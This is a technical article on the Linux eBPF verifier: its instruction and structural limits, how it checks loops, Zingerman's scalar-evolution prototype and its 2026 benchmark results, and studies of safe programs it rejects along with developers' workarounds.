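The inlined program's 256th round is as safe as the first 255, because it reads the same 64 map entries within the same bounds. The program was rejected only because that version of the verifier could not finish analysing this bytecode within its budget. LWN's *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution* (2026) similarly describes the verifier as mistakenly hitting the limit on loops that a better implementation could handle.

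This makes the limit awkward for anyone who distributes eBPF programs. Developers can count the instructions in a compiled program, but they usually have to load it to learn how many the verifier will process, and that number can change with the next kernel. *In search of a stable BPF verifier* (Alden, 2025) notes that the kernel's usual promise to keep existing software working does not cover eBPF, and that new kernels do break existing programs.

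Without the limit, a program with a few dozen badly placed branches could occupy the verifier for years. But counting instructions limits the verifier's running time only roughly. In September 2026, kernel developers fixed a case in which a program consisted of 131,072 jumps that each led to the next instruction. The verifier analysed it quickly, well within the million-instruction limit, and then spent a long time deleting the useless jumps one by one. That work did not count towards the limit, and an administrator could not interrupt it until the fix.

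The benefit of raising the limit depends on why a program exceeds it. At the speed Starovoitov reported in 2019, checking ten million instructions would take about a second, which many administrators could accept when loading software they trust. This tenfold increase would allow about ten times as many outer iterations in a nested loop like the one in viveksb007's test. For the chain of independent tests without pruning, it would raise the maximum number of tests from 18 to 21. Better pruning would let the same chain grow to thousands of tests under the present limit.

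### The other fixed limits

Several other limits restrict the form of a program, and developers can usually check these by reading the code. *DOOM in the kernel, or fibers in eBPF* (ayles, 2026) lists three of them among the obstacles to running the game in the kernel: the small stack, the five argument registers and the limited call depth.

| Limit | Original rule | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
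| Stack | 512 bytes, shared by all functions in a chain of calls | In force, but some program types now get 512 bytes for each function |
| Call depth | Eight levels including the main program, and no recursion | In force |
| Arguments | Five, each in a 64-bit register | Lifted for static functions and many kernel functions, in force for global functions |
| Jump distance | About 32,000 instructions in either direction | Lifted for unconditional jumps in 2023 |

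The limit on jump distance comes from the 16-bit field in which an instruction stores it. The limit had little effect while programs could have only 4,096 instructions, but it became an obstacle once they could have a million. Linux 6.6 added an unconditional jump with a 32-bit field. Conditional jumps still use the 16-bit field, but a compiler can extend their reach by directing them to a nearby long jump.

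The limit on function arguments changed most recently. eBPF passes arguments in registers r1 to r5, so a program had to put a sixth value in memory and pass a pointer to it. *[BPF] Support Stack Arguments* (Song, 2026) proposed a change to the clang compiler that places further arguments on the stack, partly because five had become too few for some kernel functions that eBPF programs call directly. Song's matching kernel patches left out global functions. By the end of May, *selftests/bpf* (Mohan, 2026) was extending the kernel's tests to at least ten arguments, because 64-bit Arm processors pass the first eight in registers and calls with eight or fewer never tested the new code.

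A related restriction affected values wider than a register, so a C function could not return a structure of two 64-bit numbers. Such values are common in Rust, where a function that may fail typically returns a result together with a marker for success or failure. Song (2026), in *BPF*, reported in October that functions could now accept and return values of up to 16 bytes, with the newest compiler and on the main processor types. A 16-byte argument takes up two of the five argument registers, so a global function can accept at most two such arguments and one ordinary number.

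## Loops: proving that they end, or stopping them at run time

A program that is certain to end can still run inside a kernel for so long that, to the machine's owner, it is no better than an endless loop. The helper function `bpf_loop` calls a piece of the program up to 2^23 times (8,388,608), and that piece may itself call `bpf_loop`. Two nested calls can run the innermost code about 7 × 10^13 times, which takes more than 19 hours if each run takes a billionth of a second. A third level would raise that to about 18,700 years.

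In a 2018 discussion among LWN readers, ibukanov suggested a simple instruction that repeats code a fixed number of times. dskoll answered that a few nested loops would soon add up to billions of iterations. ibukanov replied that a programmer can always rewrite nested loops as a single loop. dskoll then pointed out that a function called inside a loop can contain its own loop, so the verifier would have to follow every call as well.

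Linux has since added several kinds of loop. The verifier proves that some of them end. For the others, the kernel guarantees at run time that they end, so the verifier only has to show that each iteration is safe.

### Unrolled and bounded loops

Before Linux 5.3, the verifier rejected any program that could jump back to an earlier instruction. Programmers could still write loops in C if the compiler unrolled them, which means writing out the body once for each round:

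```c
#pragma unroll
for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++) {
    /* do something */
}
```

As eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* explains, unrolling works only when the compiler knows the number of rounds in advance, and it makes the program longer. A kernel test based on a profiler for Python has five loops, each running 600 rounds of about 110 instructions, and the whole program is about 1,500 instructions long. Fully unrolling all five loops would take some 330,000 instructions, 80 times the 4,096 that Linux allowed before version 5.2. Even a partly unrolled version, in which the compiler makes about 150 copies of each loop body and runs through them four times, has 82,000 instructions.

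The kernel developers first considered a textbook method for accepting real loops. The 2018 slide deck *bounded loops* describes how the verifier would find each loop in the program's control-flow graph, identify the variable that counts its iterations, prove that this variable must reach its limit, and then check the body once with the worst possible values. Starovoitov's patches, which Borkmann added to the kernel's development code in 2019 in *Merge branch 'bpf-bounded-loops'*, use a simpler method. The verifier follows the loop, one iteration after another, until it reaches the exit.

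This method doesn't need a tidy counter. One of the tests that came with the patches has a loop that works like this one:

```c
n = 0;
do {
    n += (ctx->rax & 1) ? 3 : 7;
} while (n <= 40);
```

Each round adds 3 or 7 to n, depending on a bit whose value is unknown during verification, so the verifier follows both branches every time. Whichever branches the program takes, n passes 40 after 6 to 14 rounds, and the verifier confirms this by simulating them. Another test has an outer loop of 300 rounds, with an inner loop that runs one more time in each round. The verifier simulates all 44,850 runs of the inner body.

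The drawback is that every iteration, and every branch within it, counts towards the limit of one million processed instructions. A loop of 100 iterations with 20 instructions and a few branches in its body uses up several thousand. Loops with large bodies use far more. In another of the 2019 tests, the verifier processed about 350,000 instructions to check a program of 20,800, of which 19,000 were in a loop.

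According to eBPF Docs, a common mistake is to let an unchecked number set the length of a loop. Suppose a program scans the body of an IP packet and takes the number of iterations from the packet's 16-bit length field. The verifier has to allow for 65,535 iterations, so a loop of only 16 instructions exceeds the instruction budget. Programmers usually fix this by capping the number of iterations, for example at 100. The verifier accepts the capped program, which now ignores everything after the first 100 bytes. Those bytes are usually enough in practice, but a filter that has to find a pattern anywhere in the packet needs another kind of loop.

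### Loops that the kernel runs

Linux 5.13 added a helper, `bpf_for_each_map_elem`, that goes through the entries of a map and calls a function of the program for each one. Linux 5.17 generalised the idea with `bpf_loop`, which takes a number of rounds, a function to call (the callback) and a pointer to data that all the rounds share:

```c
static int add(__u32 index, struct totals *t)
{
    t->sum += index;
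    return 0;               /* 0: carry on, 1: stop */
}

bpf_loop(1000000, add, &t, 0);
```

The loop is now ordinary kernel code, which always stops after the requested number of iterations. The verifier therefore does not need to prove that the loop ends, so it can accept a million iterations without analyzing each one.

The verifier has to allow for the callback running zero times, once or many times. One test in *verifier iterating callbacks* has a callback that is harmless in its first round, where it replaces a valid pointer in the shared data with an invalid one, but writes through that pointer in the second. Another test is unsafe only if the callback never runs, because the code after the loop relies on something the callback should have set. The verifier analyses the callback repeatedly, each time starting from the state the previous round left, until a round produces nothing new.

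Programmers found callbacks awkward, since the body of the loop has to move into a separate function and reach its variables through a pointer. Linux 6.4 offered an alternative, the open-coded iterator. The program creates an iterator, repeatedly asks it for the next element, and destroys it at the end:

```c
struct bpf_iter_num rounds;
int *n;

bpf_iter_num_new(&rounds, 0, 3);          /* create: 0, 1, 2 */
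while ((n = bpf_iter_num_next(&rounds)))  /* ask for the next */
    total += *n;
bpf_iter_num_destroy(&rounds);            /* clean up */
```

The loop is back in the program's own code, but it still depends on the kernel to end. The function `bpf_iter_num_next` must eventually return NULL and keep returning it. The macros `bpf_for` and `bpf_repeat` hide the three iterator calls, so `bpf_for(i, 0, 3)` reads almost like a normal `for` loop. Other iterators go through kernel objects instead of numbers.

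At each call to the next-element function, the verifier analyzes two cases. In the first, the function returns NULL, and the verifier checks the code after the loop. In the second, the function returns another element, and the verifier checks the loop body until it reaches the same call again. If the earlier state at that call already covers the new one, the verifier has finished with the loop. A simple loop needs two states, however many times it runs.

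### When a repeated state is a proof

If the verifier returns to a state it has already analysed in a bounded loop, it rejects the program with the message "infinite loop detected". In an iterator loop, it can instead stop analysing the loop without rejecting the program.

This is because a bounded loop ends only if something in the program changes, such as a counter that reaches its limit. If an iteration leaves the verifier's recorded state unchanged, then as far as the verifier can tell, the loop is no closer to ending and the next iteration will change nothing either. With an iterator, the kernel guarantees that the iterations will run out. A repeated state then shows only that checking the body again would reveal nothing new, so if one more iteration is safe, all later ones are too.

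The verifier can reject a loop that always ends, because its abstract state can repeat while the real values change. For example, a program might start at some process and follow parent pointers until it reaches the first process on the machine. The chain is short and always ends, but the verifier records only "pointer to a process" in every round, so it rejects the loop as endless. Adding an iterator or a counter to the program prevents this false rejection.

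Borkmann's merge also notes that the comparison does not catch every endless loop, because some change the state on each iteration. The limit on processed instructions then stops the analysis.

An iterator loop can contain an ordinary endless loop, which the kernel's guarantee that the iterator will end doesn't prevent. To tell the two apart, the verifier increments a depth counter each time it assumes the iterator has returned another element. If a state repeats at a greater depth, the outer loop has moved to another iteration. If the depth is the same, the program is in an inner loop that never fetches an element from the iterator, and the verifier rejects the program.

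Comparing states inside an unfinished loop also has to be stricter than ordinary pruning, which ignores differences in numbers that no safety check has depended on so far. In a loop, the verifier may not have reached the check yet. Suppose r7 is −16 when the loop starts, one branch of the body changes it to −32, and another branch uses it as the offset for a read from the stack. The verifier may come back to the iterator with −32 before it has ever followed the branch with the read. If it ignored the difference, it would drop this path and miss an unsafe read at −32. It therefore requires every value in the new state to lie within the range recorded in the old one, even if no check has depended on that value yet.

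That rule needs an exception for harmless counters. A loop that counts its own rounds has 0 in the first, 1 in the second and 2 in the third, and none of these values lies within the range of the one before. In November 2023, Starovoitov committed a change that adds this exception for callbacks, as the kernel already did for iterators. If a number differs from one round to the next and no check has depended on it, the verifier replaces it with "any number". The next round then fits within the state, and the analysis ends. Replacing a precise state with a broader one that covers many rounds is called widening.

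The verifier still had errors. In a loop, it has to trace its marks for precise numbers around the loop as well as back through the program. For loops like `bpf_loop`, which have no backward jump in the program's own code, it did not collect the links from later iterations to earlier ones. Some saved states therefore lacked the marks they needed, and the verifier could accept an unsafe program. Starovoitov later committed a fix.

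### Stopping a loop from inside

An iterator still requires the programmer to specify what to iterate over. In March 2024 Starovoitov introduced `may_goto`, an instruction that removes this requirement. It does nothing until the loop reaches its limit, then jumps out of the loop. C programmers can add it to any `for` or `while` loop with the `cond_break` macro.

The allowance is a hidden counter. When the verifier finds `may_goto` in a function, it reserves eight extra bytes on the stack, sets them to 8,388,608 at the start of the function, and replaces the instruction with four others:

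```
load the hidden counter
if it is 0, jump out of the loop
subtract 1
store the result
```

The verifier treats `may_goto` much like an iterator call. It checks the code after the loop on the assumption that the loop may stop at any iteration, and checks the body until the states converge. A loop that the counter cuts short therefore cannot break the kernel's memory rules, but it can give a wrong result. If the counter runs out while a program is summing a list, the program continues with a partial sum unless its author has handled that case.

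Counting rounds limits running time only loosely, because rounds vary in length. All the loops in one function share one counter, so nesting them does not multiply the number of rounds allowed, but a function called from inside a loop starts with a new counter at every call. A newer version of the instruction measures time instead and ends the loop after a quarter of a second. Eight million rounds take longer than that if each needs more than 30 nanoseconds.

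The timed version depends on support in the just-in-time compiler for each type of processor, and developers were still adding that support in 2026. In July, Töpel (2026) approved patches by Feng Jiang for RISC-V, an open processor design, after Jiang had tested the timeout on an emulated machine. A quarter of a second is a generous limit for a program that handles a single packet, but none of the earlier forms of loop had a specific time limit.

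Starovoitov notes that `may_goto` works particularly well with arenas, which are large memory areas that an eBPF program shares with ordinary software. The program doesn't have to bounds-check its arena pointers, so the verifier has to track very little about them and the states in a loop soon match. Compilers could also use `may_goto` to supply the standard C functions that copy memory and compare text, which contain loops of no fixed length.

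### Nearly the same loop, at very different cost

With so many mechanisms, a small change in how a program is written can determine whether the verifier accepts it and how much work the verifier does. Each of the following loops adds up the 100 elements of an array `a`, reading exactly entries 0 to 99. In each, `i` is unsigned.

| Loop | Verdict | Rounds analysed |
|---|---|---|
| `for (i = 0; i < 100; i++) sum += a[i];` | Accepted | 100 |
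| `for (i = 0; i < 100; cond_break, i++) sum += a[i];` | Accepted | 100 |
| `for (i = zero; i < 100; cond_break, i++) sum += a[i];` | Accepted | About 2, for any length |
| `i = 0; bpf_repeat(100) { sum += a[i]; i++; }` | Refused | 100, then an error |

The first is a plain bounded loop. The second adds `cond_break`, which should let the analysis stop early, but it makes no difference. Starovoitov (2024) explained why in a patch that May. The test `i < 100` makes the value of `i` matter, so the verifier tracks it exactly and treats 0, 1 and 2 as three different states. It therefore treats the loop as a bounded one.

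The third loop differs only in that i starts at the value of `zero`, a global variable that holds 0. The verifier doesn't rely on that value, because a variable in memory could have changed, so it assumes that i could start as anything. The test narrows i to the range from 0 to 99, which is enough for the array access. After one iteration the range is 1 to 99, which lies within the first range, so the verifier stops. It does less work because the programmer has kept it from treating i's starting value as a known constant.

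In the last loop, the program keeps its own counter, `i`, alongside an iterator. The iterator runs the loop 100 times, so `i` never exceeds 99. But the verifier does not track how many times the iterator has run, and the program never compares `i` with 100. The verifier therefore has to allow for another iteration, in which `a[100]` would be outside the array. `bpf_for(i, 0, 100)` avoids the problem because `i` comes from the iterator and the macro keeps it between 0 and 99.

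Programmers have to learn these differences by trial, since all four loops do the same thing and are equally safe. *Loops handling by BPF verifier and what should we do about it?* (Zingerman, December 2025) gives two causes for such problems. Widening was too crude because it went straight from one value to "any number", and the verifier could not work out the bounds of induction variables, which change by a fixed amount in each iteration.

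### Covering all rounds at once

A less aggressive form of widening would represent the counter of a loop from 0 to 1,000 as exactly that range, so the verifier could check the loop body for all those values together.

Elazar Gershuni and colleagues had built a verifier, PREVAIL, around this idea in 2019. It merges the states of different paths where the paths meet, and widens the result when it returns to the start of a loop. To compensate for the lost precision, it tracks the differences between pairs of registers as well as each register's range. It can therefore handle cases such as r9 = r6 + 8, which a verifier that tracks each register separately cannot. On hundreds of real programs it produced no more false rejections than the Linux verifier, and it accepted loops, which the Linux verifier rejected at the time.

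Linux nevertheless kept its own verifier, and added bounded loops the same year. PREVAIL became the verifier for Microsoft's eBPF for Windows. Chaignon (2026), in *eBPF Research*, still lists it with proof-carrying code and safe languages as a possible replacement for the Linux kernel's design. The recorded FOSDEM talk *mitigating bugs in the linux ebpf verifier* (2025) considers PREVAIL and Rust as second layers of checking that could make up for bugs in the first. According to the talk, the Rust compiler does not check whether a program terminates, because ordinary applications don't need it to.

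Widening does not prove termination either. Once the widened state covers another round, the verifier has shown only that the loop body is safe for any number of rounds, which can also be true of an endless loop. For iterators, the kernel guarantees that the loop ends. For an ordinary `for` loop, the verifier has to calculate an upper limit on the number of rounds.

Zingerman's prototype of 2026 does so with scalar evolution, a technique that compilers use to describe how a variable develops in a loop. Before the main analysis begins, the prototype looks for a formula of the form

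r_k = r_0 + k × s

for each register that the loop changes. Here r_0 is the register's value when the loop starts, r_k its value after k rounds, and s the amount it changes in each round. In a loop that adds 1 to i and 8 to a pointer p, the formulas are i_k = i_0 + k and p_k = p_0 + 8k. Compilers can also handle formulas with k² and higher powers, but Zingerman left those out on the assumption that most eBPF loops just count or step through memory.

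To find the formulas, the prototype runs through the loop's body with symbols in place of values. For example, a register that starts as `i` becomes `i + 1` after an increment. Where two paths meet, the prototype keeps the register's expression if both paths produce the same one, and otherwise marks the register as unknown. It can therefore handle an `if` whose two branches each add 1 to `i`. The 2019 loop that adds either 3 or 7 has no such formula, so the old method of going through every iteration still works better for that loop.

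The number of rounds follows from the loop's exit test, which Zingerman calls the latch. The prototype looks for a conditional jump that can leave the loop and that every round must pass before it can go back to the start. If the test is i < N, the loop runs for

k_max = (N − i_0) / s

rounds, rounded up if the division is not exact. Consider this loop:

```c
i = 0;
while (i < 1000) {
    ...
    i++;
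}
```

Here i_0 is 0, s is 1 and N is 1,000, so the loop runs 1,000 times. When the main analysis reaches the start of the loop, it widens i to the range from 0 to 1,000. The loop test narrows this to 0 to 999, and the verifier checks the body with that range. After the increment, i lies between 1 and 1,000. This range is within the one already covered, so the verifier stops when it reaches the start of the loop again. It also establishes that i is exactly 1,000 after the loop. The verifier visits the start of the loop only twice, and would do the same if N were a million.

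The prototype analyses nested loops from the inside out, and when it analyses an outer loop, it treats every register that the inner loop changes as unknown. The additions are fairly small, at about 350 lines of code to find the loops and 60 to work out which jumps every iteration must pass through. Connecting this code to the rest of the verifier was harder.

### When one register has no formula

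The trouble starts with a loop like this, in which p changes in a way that no linear formula describes:

```c
i = 0; p = ...;
while (i < 1000) {
    p = f(p);
    i++;
}
```

Widening increases the verifier's work here because the prototype can widen i but not p. Since p has a new value in every round, the states never match, and the verifier still has to go through the loop 1,000 times. But it now tracks i only as a value between 0 and 1,000, so the exit test could go either way each time, and the verifier follows both outcomes. It analyses the rest of the program up to 1,000 times, once for each value of p, although a real run leaves the loop only once, with the last of these values. If the rest of the program contains another such loop, the numbers of analyses multiply.

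Zingerman fixed this by adding a countdown. The prototype already has the loop's iteration count, so it can force the loop's test to continue until the countdown reaches zero and then to exit, which leaves only one state leaving the loop. However, the verifier must again follow a loop with such a register one iteration at a time, and the countdown logic is spread across several parts of the verifier, making the whole hard to reason about.

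The prototype had other gaps. It handled exit tests that compare unsigned 64-bit numbers, but not signed or 32-bit comparisons, and C loop counters are usually `int`, a signed 32-bit type. It found no formula for a variable that merely copies another, such as `j` in a loop that sets `j = i`. When a program temporarily saved a register's value on the stack, the prototype assumed that no write through another pointer overwrote it. If one did, the formula would be wrong, and the verifier could accept an unsafe program. Zingerman planned a further analysis to rule this out.

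### The test of May 2026

Zingerman ran the ordinary verifier and the prototype on 6,705 programs and compared how many instructions each processed. The ordinary verifier processed more than 10,000 instructions for each of 382 programs, which Zingerman classed as complex.

| Source | Programs | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel's own tests | 4,656 | 47 |
| Programs that schedule processes | 375 | 24 |
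| Meta's internal programs | 1,540 | 269 |
| Cilium | 134 | 42 |
| Total | 6,705 | 382 |

Among the complex programs, the count fell by more than half for 89, fell by 10 to 50 per cent for another 54, and changed by less than 10 per cent for 163. In the best cases, programs that had taken 230,000 to 340,000 instructions now took 10,000 to 41,000, a reduction of 87 to 96 per cent.

The prototype noticeably cut the verifier's work for 143 of the 382 programs, or 37 per cent. Seven in ten of the complex programs come from Meta, and another company's programs might have different loops. Developers had also already shaped the programs from Meta, Cilium and the schedulers to suit the current verifier. The figures therefore show how much work the method saves on existing programs, but not how many it would let in that developers have given up on or never tried to write.

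However, the prototype also rejected 38 programs that the ordinary verifier accepts. Five of them, including three versions of one scheduling program, hit the limit of one million instructions. The other 33 failed after very few instructions. Twelve of those were copies of a function that allocates memory in an arena and appears in several schedulers. The prototype accepted another 33 programs but had to process more instructions than the ordinary verifier. For 29 similar programs from Meta, the count rose by about 27 per cent, from 63,000 to 80,000. For four versions of another scheduling program, it rose from 12,000–27,000 to 144,000–166,000.

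Zingerman had not yet traced the individual causes when presenting these results, but the method could produce them in two obvious ways. One is by giving the verifier more work. After a number is widened, a test that had one possible outcome in each round has two, and the verifier must follow both.

The other is lost precision, which would fit the early failures better. For example, a loop might raise i from 0 to 9 while lowering j from 9 to 0, and read entry i + j of a ten-entry array in each round. The sum is always 9, so every read is safe. The old method, which goes round by round, adds 0 and 9, then 1 and 8, and accepts the program after only ten rounds. Widening records only that i and j each range from 0 to 9, not which values occur together. The verifier then has to allow for sums up to 18, so it rejects the program.

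### Two ways forward

Zingerman proposed two simpler designs. In the first, the verifier would widen only if every register that the loop changes has a formula, and would otherwise follow the loop one iteration at a time, as it does now. This would remove the countdown, but a single changed register without a formula would prevent any widening.

The second design would widen every register that a loop changes. On entering the loop, the verifier would give each of these registers its calculated range if it has a formula and treat it as completely unknown if it has none. Every loop would then converge after a small, fixed number of visits, whatever its length. Zingerman expected some false rejections, because the verifier would reject a program that used an unknown register as an index or offset without checking it again inside the loop. Under the present rules, a short loop like this passes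 without the extra check.

The two methods reject different safe programs. A verifier that follows each iteration accepts short loops with complicated bodies but rejects long ones. Widening everything allows loops of any length, provided the programmer writes down the bounds that the verifier can no longer work out.

In May, Zingerman had not settled on either, and intended to combine the loop analysis with a wider modernisation of the verifier, which was part of a plan to run ordinary Rust code in the kernel. In October, *Rust-BPF updates* (Starovoitov, 2026) listed scalar evolution among the known building blocks for that plan and described a more fundamental rewrite of the verifier as "still necessary".

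## Safe programs refused: causes, counts and workarounds

A loop that reads entry i + j of an array, where the counters i and j always add up to 9, can fail verification under widening because the verifier keeps a separate range for each counter and doesn't track their sum. The same problem occurs in programs without loops whenever safety depends on how two values relate.

### Two stack traces in one buffer

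A profiler records which functions are running at a given moment, both in an ordinary program and in the kernel beneath it. The helper function `bpf_get_stack` provides this information as a stack trace, a list of code addresses. The caller tells it where to write and how many bytes it may write at most, and it returns the number of bytes written or a negative error code. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, discuss a program that places two traces one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

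```c
usize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, buf, 800, USER_STACK);
if (usize < 0)
    return 0;
ksize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, buf + usize, 800 - usize, 0);
```

If the first trace takes 300 bytes, the second call starts at byte 300 and may write up to 500 bytes. For any value of `usize`, the second write ends by byte usize + (800 − usize) = 800, so the program is safe.

After the error check, the verifier's range for `usize` is 0 to 800. It subtracts this range from 800 to get the range of the remaining length, also 0 to 800. It then adds the two upper limits to find how far the second write could reach, gets 1,600, and rejects the program. The write could reach that far only if `usize` were 800 in the offset and 0 in the length at the same time, which is impossible.

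Testing whether `usize + (800 - usize)` is at most 800 before the second call would not help. The condition is always true, so an optimising compiler deletes the test. Even if the test remained, the verifier would apply the result to the register that holds the sum, but the program passes the offset and the length to the helper, not the sum. The kernel's own test program for this helper instead uses a 1,600-byte buffer, half of which it never needs. According to a comment in the code, this is acceptable because the map has only one entry. A programmer who can't spare the memory could give each trace a fixed 400 bytes, but each could then hold at most 50 addresses, even when the other left most of its space empty.

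Some relational analyses would accept the original program, because they record limits on combinations of values as well as on single values. Zones, the simplest common kind, record limits on differences such as x − y. Octagons add limits on sums such as x + y, and polyhedra allow any linear inequality. The buffer example depends on the offset and the length adding up to 800, which an octagon would capture but the differences that PREVAIL tracks would not.

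This precision takes a lot of memory and computation. An octagon can hold four limits for every pair of values, one each on x + y, x − y, y − x and −x − y. An eBPF function has ten writable registers and 64 eight-byte stack slots, which makes 74 values and 2,701 pairs, so a full octagon has 10,804 limits in addition to the ranges. The standard method for working out what these limits imply about one another takes steps proportional to the cube of the number of values, here about 405,000, while the verifier spends only around 100 nanoseconds on each instruction at the speed Starovoitov reported in 2019. Real programs use fewer stack slots, and faster methods update only part of the record, but state pruning would still have to save and compare all the remaining limits.

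Cai and colleagues consider relational analyses and general-purpose solvers impractical inside the kernel because they would run too slowly and add too much code. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, puts the size of such a solver at more than 500,000 lines. The amount of code matters because a mistake in any part of the verifier's reasoning could let an unsafe program into the kernel.

Linux has instead added support for particular relations one at a time. According to Yu, the verifier has tracked equal registers since 2020 and registers that differ by a constant since 2024. Cai and colleagues' claim that it tracks no equalities between registers is therefore too strong. In 2026, Vineet Gupta proposed a patch that would also track when only the lower 32 bits of two registers are equal. None of these relations covers a register that equals 800 minus another, so the verifier still rejects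 the buffer program. A proof submitted with the program can supply the missing fact.

### Code that no run can reach

Imprecise ranges can also lead the verifier into parts of a program that never execute. If it finds a fault there, it rejects the whole program. Sun gives a short example, which in simplified notation reads:

```
w1 = a random 32-bit number
w1 = w1 >> 31             /* signed shift: 0 or -1 */
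w1 = w1 & -134            /* 0 or -134 */
if w1 > -1 goto out
if w1 != -136 goto out
r1 = r2                   /* r2 has no value yet */
```

Here w1 is the lower half of register r1. After the third line it can only be 0 or −134, so the program always jumps to `out` and never executes the last line. But the verifier stores a range and a pattern of known and unknown bits, and both allow −136. It therefore follows the path to the last line, finds that the program reads r2 before writing to it, and rejects the program.

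In other cases, the verifier's records show that a path is impossible. For example, a register's recorded range may be 5 to 11 while its known bits allow only 4 or 12, so no value satisfies both. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) proves that if such a contradiction appears after a branch, no run can take that branch.

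The verifier cannot record that a register has no possible value, and it often failed to detect the contradiction. When it later reconciled its two records of the register, the resulting range could have a minimum above its maximum. It then reset the register to "any number" and continued analysing the dead code with even less information about the register. Analysing such code can cause false rejections and use up the limit of one million processed instructions.

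Kernel developers spent more than three years patching individual cases, in versions 5.19 to 7.1. In one incident, the kernel rejected valid Cilium programs after a machine restarted, and an entire Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run packaged applications together) lost its network connections.

Vishwanathan and colleagues propose a quick general test that uses a function they wrote, `tnum_step`, which takes a number and a bit pattern and returns the next higher number that fits the pattern. A range from L to U contains a fitting number if and only if L fits or the next fitting number after L is no higher than U. In the example, 5 does not fit and the next number that does is 12, which is above 11, so the verifier can abandon the branch. The test needs at most one call to `tnum_step`, however large the range is. The full check, which also covers the verifier's signed and 32-bit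 ranges, added an average overhead of 1.48 per cent to verification across the kernel's tests and production programs such as Cilium's.

`tnum_step` is now part of Linux, but it would not get Sun's program accepted, because −136 fits both the range and the bits that the verifier recorded. The verifier had already lost the necessary information at the `&` instruction, before it reached either branch.

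### Correct source and unverifiable bytecode

C programmers and the compiler that turns their source into bytecode both follow the rules of C, but the verifier has further requirements, most of which the compiler does not account for. Jia and colleagues call this mismatch the language-verifier gap. One of their cases comes from Cilium and involves the `data` field, which gives a networking program the address of a packet's first byte.

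The kernel's header file declares `data` as a 32-bit number, even though an address on a 64-bit machine takes up 64 bits. This works because, after verification, the kernel replaces each load of the field with a load of the full address from its own internal structure. The verifier therefore treats the result of the load as a packet pointer.

The compiler sees only the 32-bit declaration. From Cilium's source, it produced bytecode like this:

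```
r9 = *(u32 *)(r7 + 76)    /* load data */
w6 = w9                   /* copy the lower 32 bits */
...
r2 = *(u8 *)(r6 + 22)     /* read a byte of the packet */
```

The second instruction cuts off the upper half of the 64-bit address in r9. It would have copied the whole value if `data` were really a 32-bit number. The verifier recorded r6 as a plain number between 0 and 4,294,967,295 and rejected the attempt to read memory through it.

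Jia and colleagues count this as a rejection of a safe program. The C source was safe, but the verifier was right to reject the bytecode, because r6 would have held only half an address when the program ran. Kernel developers had to fix a crash with a similar cause, in which the verifier accepted a program that loaded the same field as a signed 32-bit number. When the kernel rewrote the load, it added an instruction that sign-extended the lower half of the packet's address, which could make the address invalid.

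Cilium's developers solved the problem by loading the field with short inline assembly, which the compiler does not optimise, so the result goes straight into a full register and stays a pointer.

In another case, a program read a 32-bit field but used only its upper 16 bits. The compiler replaced this with a 16-bit load, and the verifier refused it because the load's size did not match the field's. The developers added the C keyword `volatile`, which makes the compiler perform the load as written.

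Switching off compiler optimisation does not solve the problem of false rejections. According to Jia and colleagues, many eBPF programs pass only when developers compile them at `-O2`, because the verifier relies on the code patterns that this level produces. Zheng and colleagues describe a program that passes one field of its context to a small function, which adds 1 to it. With optimisation off, the compiler produces bytecode in which the verifier misclassifies a pointer as a plain number. Changing the compiler setting fixes this without changing the source.

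### How developers get around a refusal

Jia and colleagues studied how developers respond to false rejections by searching commit logs for keywords and reading the results by hand. The logs came from Cilium, Aya (a library for writing eBPF programs in Rust) and Katran (a Meta program that distributes network traffic among servers). They found 72 commits in which developers had changed a program because of the verifier, and confirmed that every original program was safe.

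| Workaround | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting or simplifying a program that exceeds a limit | 27 | Dividing one program into several |
| Steering the compiler | 22 | Cilium's inline assembly for `data` |
| Changing code to help the verifier | 15 | Reading a value from its original structure instead of from a copy on the stack |
| Avoiding a verifier bug | 9 | Rewriting a valid access to the context |
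| Reimplementing a standard function | 1 | Aya's own routines for filling and copying memory |

The numbers add up to 74. The extra two are probably BMC and Electrode, two research projects whose verifier problems the study also discusses.

Some of the 15 changes made to help the verifier went against normal good practice. In one Cilium program, two kinds of network policy needed the same final steps, so the developers had written these steps once and used a `goto` to reach them from both places. Where the two paths joined, the verifier treated the pointer to the policy as a plain number. The developers had to move the shared steps into an inline function, which gave each path its own copy.

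In another program, the verifier failed to track a number that the compiler had saved on the stack. When the program loaded the number back, the verifier treated it as a pointer and rejected the load because of its size. Cilium's developers avoided this by rereading the number from its original structure. Neither edit changes what the program does, and a reader of the source would have no reason to think either was needed.

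### Why two studies give such different pictures

All the programs in this study were safe before the developers changed them. Zheng and colleagues reproduced 235 rejections, of which only 44 (19 per cent) involved correct source code. They traced 18 of these to the compiler, 14 to the environment (such as a badly configured system) and 12 to the verifier. The two results are compatible because the researchers collected and classified their cases differently.

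| | Jia and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Commit logs of three established projects | 936 reports from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's tests |
| Condition for inclusion | Developers changed a program to satisfy the verifier | The rejection occurs again with Linux 6.15.11 and clang 18 |
| Cases | 72 | 235 |
| Correct source | 72 | 44 |

Jia and colleagues looked for workarounds, so they were likely to find safe programs that the verifier had rejected. A Cilium developer who forgets a null check will normally see the rejection, add the check and commit only the corrected version, so the commit log doesn't show the mistake. Such mistakes do appear on Stack Overflow, where people post when they are stuck, and the kernel's tests add programs that are deliberately unsafe.

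Requiring that a rejection recur on one recent kernel also changes which kinds of cases end up in the sample. Zheng and colleagues dropped 701 of their 936 candidates because the programs passed on their system, needed a special environment or came without enough source code to rebuild. If a developer reported a false rejection in 2020 and a later kernel began accepting the program, the case is missing from their sample but remains in a commit log.

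How the two studies label cases matters at least as much. Zheng and colleagues count a rejection as a program bug if the repair is made in the source. By that rule the stack-trace program has a bug, since the usual repair is to double the buffer. Most of the changes that Jia and colleagues describe would also count as bug fixes, except perhaps those that only influence the compiler's output. In the largest group of program bugs, with 24 cases, the program uses a number as an offset or length without first limiting it. Some of these programs could have gone out of bounds, but in others the number may have been small enough for a reason the verifier could not detect. More than 44 of the 235 programs could therefore be safe.

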